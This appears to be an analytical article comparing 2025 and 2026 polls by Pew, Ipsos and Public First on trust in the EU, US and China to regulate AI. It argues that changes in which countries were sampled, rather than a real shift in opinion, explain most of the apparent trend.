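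Even that comparison would not show what causes what, because Pew interviewed each person only once. A third factor, such as support for Trump, could make someone both like the US and trust it on AI. It would help to interview the same people again after a power's image had changed, or to run an experiment that describes the same AI rule to everyone but tells a random half that it is European and the rest that it is Chinese. Without such evidence, the 4.5 points in the Turkish example are a guess about what would happen if opinions of the US changed, based on people who also differ in many other ways.

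## What a second Pew survey and other polls found in 2026

In 2026, Pew again asked people whether they trusted the EU, the US and China to regulate AI. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the US and 34% the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

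The figures come from *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, which Laura Silver, Richard Wike, Moira Fagan and Jordan Lippert published for Pew on 17 September 2026. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 places between February and June. The report deals mainly with jobs, inequality and awareness of AI, and Pew asked the question about regulators in only some of the 37 places.

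### Where Pew asked about regulators

CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) gives the number as 12 "countries and regions". CGTN is the international arm of China's state broadcaster.

The number of places in the 2026 survey but not the 2025 one is also 12: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew may have asked only in those places. But the World Bank classes ten of them as middle-income, while The News International counts seven, so the two press accounts conflict if Pew asked only those 12.

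None of the five places where China led was in the 2025 survey. All five are middle-income, so they should be among the seven countries used to calculate the 43%. If so, at most two of the seven could have answered the question in both years.

### Why the two surveys show no trend

In 2025 the middle-income medians were 50% for the US, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. In a direct comparison with the 2026 medians, trust in the US appears to have fallen by 15 points, and China appears to have overtaken both the US and the EU.

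The choice of countries could produce nearly all of that. If Pew had left India and Nigeria out of its nine middle-income countries in 2025, the same answers from the other seven would have given medians of 39% for China, 36% for the EU and 35% for the US. China would have been first, and each median would have been within four points of its 2026 figure.

To measure a trend, Pew would have to ask the same question in the same places twice. If Pew asked it in 12 places in 2026, and at least five of those were new, it left out at least 18 of the 25 countries from 2025. Trust in the US to regulate AI may well have fallen in Canada or Germany since then, but we can't tell from the 2026 results.

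CGTN's headline is correct for the median of the seven middle-income countries, but it is misleading about the world, or even about Pew's whole survey, because the 43% leaves out every high-income country. In 2025, China came last of the three powers in 15 of the 16 high-income countries. If Pew did ask in 12 places, and The News International's list of five is complete, China did not lead in the other seven.

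In at least two of the five countries where China led, most people did not say they trusted it. The median share who trusted China across all seven countries was 43%, so the share was 43% or lower in at least four of them, and China led in all but two of the seven.

The News International also replaced "effectively", the word in Pew's 2025 question, with "responsibly". This change rules out interpreting the question as one about control, the interpretation most favourable to China. CGTN's summary kept "effectively".

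### China's image and the image of the US

Fagan, who worked on both of Pew's AI reports, told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year. The News International presents this rise as a likely reason for the trust figures. That explanation fits the 2025 data, in which favourable views and trust were closely linked, but how favourable views of China are in these countries probably matters more than the recent rise.

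A median of 51% across the 37 places had a favourable view of China and 39% an unfavourable one, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026). Across the 25 countries also surveyed in 2025, the median favourable view rose about eight points, from 36% to 44%, with the 2026 median calculated from the national figures. The rest of the 15-point gap between 36% and 51% comes from adding 12 places where China is popular, with a median of about 64%.

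Majorities viewed China favourably in all five places where it led on AI: 90% in Pakistan, 75% in Malaysia, 72% in Sri Lanka, 57% in the West Bank and East Jerusalem and 56% in Bangladesh. Given these ratings, China could easily have led in these places in 2025 too.

The changes since 2025 are more mixed:

| Country | Favourable view of China, 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 19% | 28% | +9 |
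| Turkey | 35% | 43% | +8 |
| Indonesia | 65% | 72% | +7 |
| Germany | 29% | 33% | +4 |
| Poland | 35% | 39% | +4 |
| Mexico | 56% | 59% | +3 |
| Greece | 56% | 55% | −1 |
| Nigeria | 81% | 78% | −3 |
| Brazil | 51% | 46% | −5 |
| South Africa | 57% | 52% | −5 |

Of the six middle-income countries in the table, three moved up and three moved down. If each survey has a margin of error of four points, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, so only the changes in Turkey and Indonesia are larger than the margin of error. Even these changes would have little effect on trust. At the rates Pew found in Turkey in 2025, an eight-point rise in favourable views of China would add less than three points to the share who trust it to regulate AI.

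There is also a sizeable gap between liking China and trusting it to regulate AI. In at least two of the five places where China led, at least 56% had a favourable view of it but no more than 43% trusted it on AI. Brazil and Mexico had similar gaps in 2025. Part of the reason may be that many people have no opinion about AI regulation. In Sri Lanka, 17% didn't even give a general opinion of China.

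Views of the US have changed more clearly. Miner (2026) reports in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* that people in most countries surveyed now see China more positively than the US. For this comparison, Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 people in 36 places outside the US between 8 February and 13 May 2026.

Asia Times pointed out that the US kept its lead in only six of them, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. The Philippines was not in the 2025 survey, so at most five of the six were. China is therefore now level with or ahead of the US in at least 19 of the 24 countries from 2025, compared with seven where it was ahead a year earlier. New countries in the sample cannot explain this shift.

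Asia Times also reports that across 17 middle-income places, a median of 75% said the US interferes in other countries' affairs, and 45% said the same of China. In Pakistan, 84% considered China a reliable partner and 36% the US, while in the Philippines, 42% considered China reliable and 81% the US. Only 35% of people across 36 countries said the US contributes to peace and stability, according to News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026).

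If trust on AI still follows general image as closely as it did in 2025, the US has probably become less trusted relative to China to regulate AI in many of the countries where Pew did not ask again. There is some reason to be cautious about this prediction. If the 12 places were indeed the 12 newcomers, the US was ahead on image in at most three of them, yet China led on AI in only five. Some of the others may have put the EU first, or the US may be more trusted on AI than its image suggests.

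None of this explains why the EU did no better than the US in the seven middle-income countries. One possible reason is that people there are unfamiliar with the EU. Argentines were more often unsure about the EU than about the US or China in 2025, and the EU is probably just as unfamiliar to many people in Bangladesh or Malaysia.

### Changes in the rules

The rules that people were judging also changed between the two surveys. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. China's labelling rules took effect that September. In the US, the plan for AI dominance that Trump had ordered in January 2025 came out that July. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone a central part of it, the duties for high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 at the earliest. Pew's last interviews were in June, so the postponement itself cannot have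 affected the answers, though some people might have heard about the plan. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's speech in September, in which The News International reports she supported slowing AI development, also came too late to affect them.

### Trust in a country's AI models

A June 2026 poll appears consistent with Pew's result for China. The London consultancy Public First surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries, and most thought China was ahead of the US in AI capability, but China trailed on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). More than 90% believed that AI would transform the world (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*).

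But trusting a country's AI models is different from trusting its government to regulate AI. Someone deciding whether to use a Chinese chatbot might wonder who can read their conversations, whether the chatbot avoids certain political subjects, and whether its answers are reliable. To rate China as a regulator, they have to consider whether the government can make companies follow rules, and perhaps whether the rules are good.

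One opinion can even be favorable while the other is unfavorable. A person may avoid Chinese models because they think the state controls the companies behind them, and for the same reason consider China an effective regulator. Another may happily use an American model every day and think Washington barely regulates it. So China could lead as a regulator in Pakistan and trail on trust in Public First's poll without either result being wrong. The two polls also covered different sets of countries.

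Public First's result bears on why people in 2025 trusted China on AI slightly less than its general image would predict. If most people in 2026 believe that China has the more capable AI, worry about how China would use its control looks like a better explanation than respect for American expertise, unless opinions about who was ahead were very different in early 2025.

Views about capability may not be very firm either. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that 33% of Americans surveyed in late June 2026 were not sure whether the US or China was more advanced in developing AI.

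### Trust in national governments

Pew also surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, again using its American Trends Panel. Of these, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In the 25-country survey a year earlier, 47% of Americans distrusted "the US" to regulate AI effectively.

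Some of that 20-point difference could be a real loss of trust, but the wording probably explains much of it. If 67% distrust the government, at most 33% can trust it, which is close to the 31% Ipsos found when it also asked Americans about their government in spring 2025.

In the US, 41% of respondents thought that federal AI regulation would not go far enough and 27% that it would go too far, according to a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index by ISCA, the professional body for Singapore's chartered accountants. Many of the Americans who distrust their government on AI therefore probably expect too little regulation.

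Across the countries Ipsos surveyed, an average of 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and in Singapore 81% did. The average is almost the same as Pew's median of 55% for trust in people's own countries, but only because large differences between the two surveys in individual countries partly cancel out.
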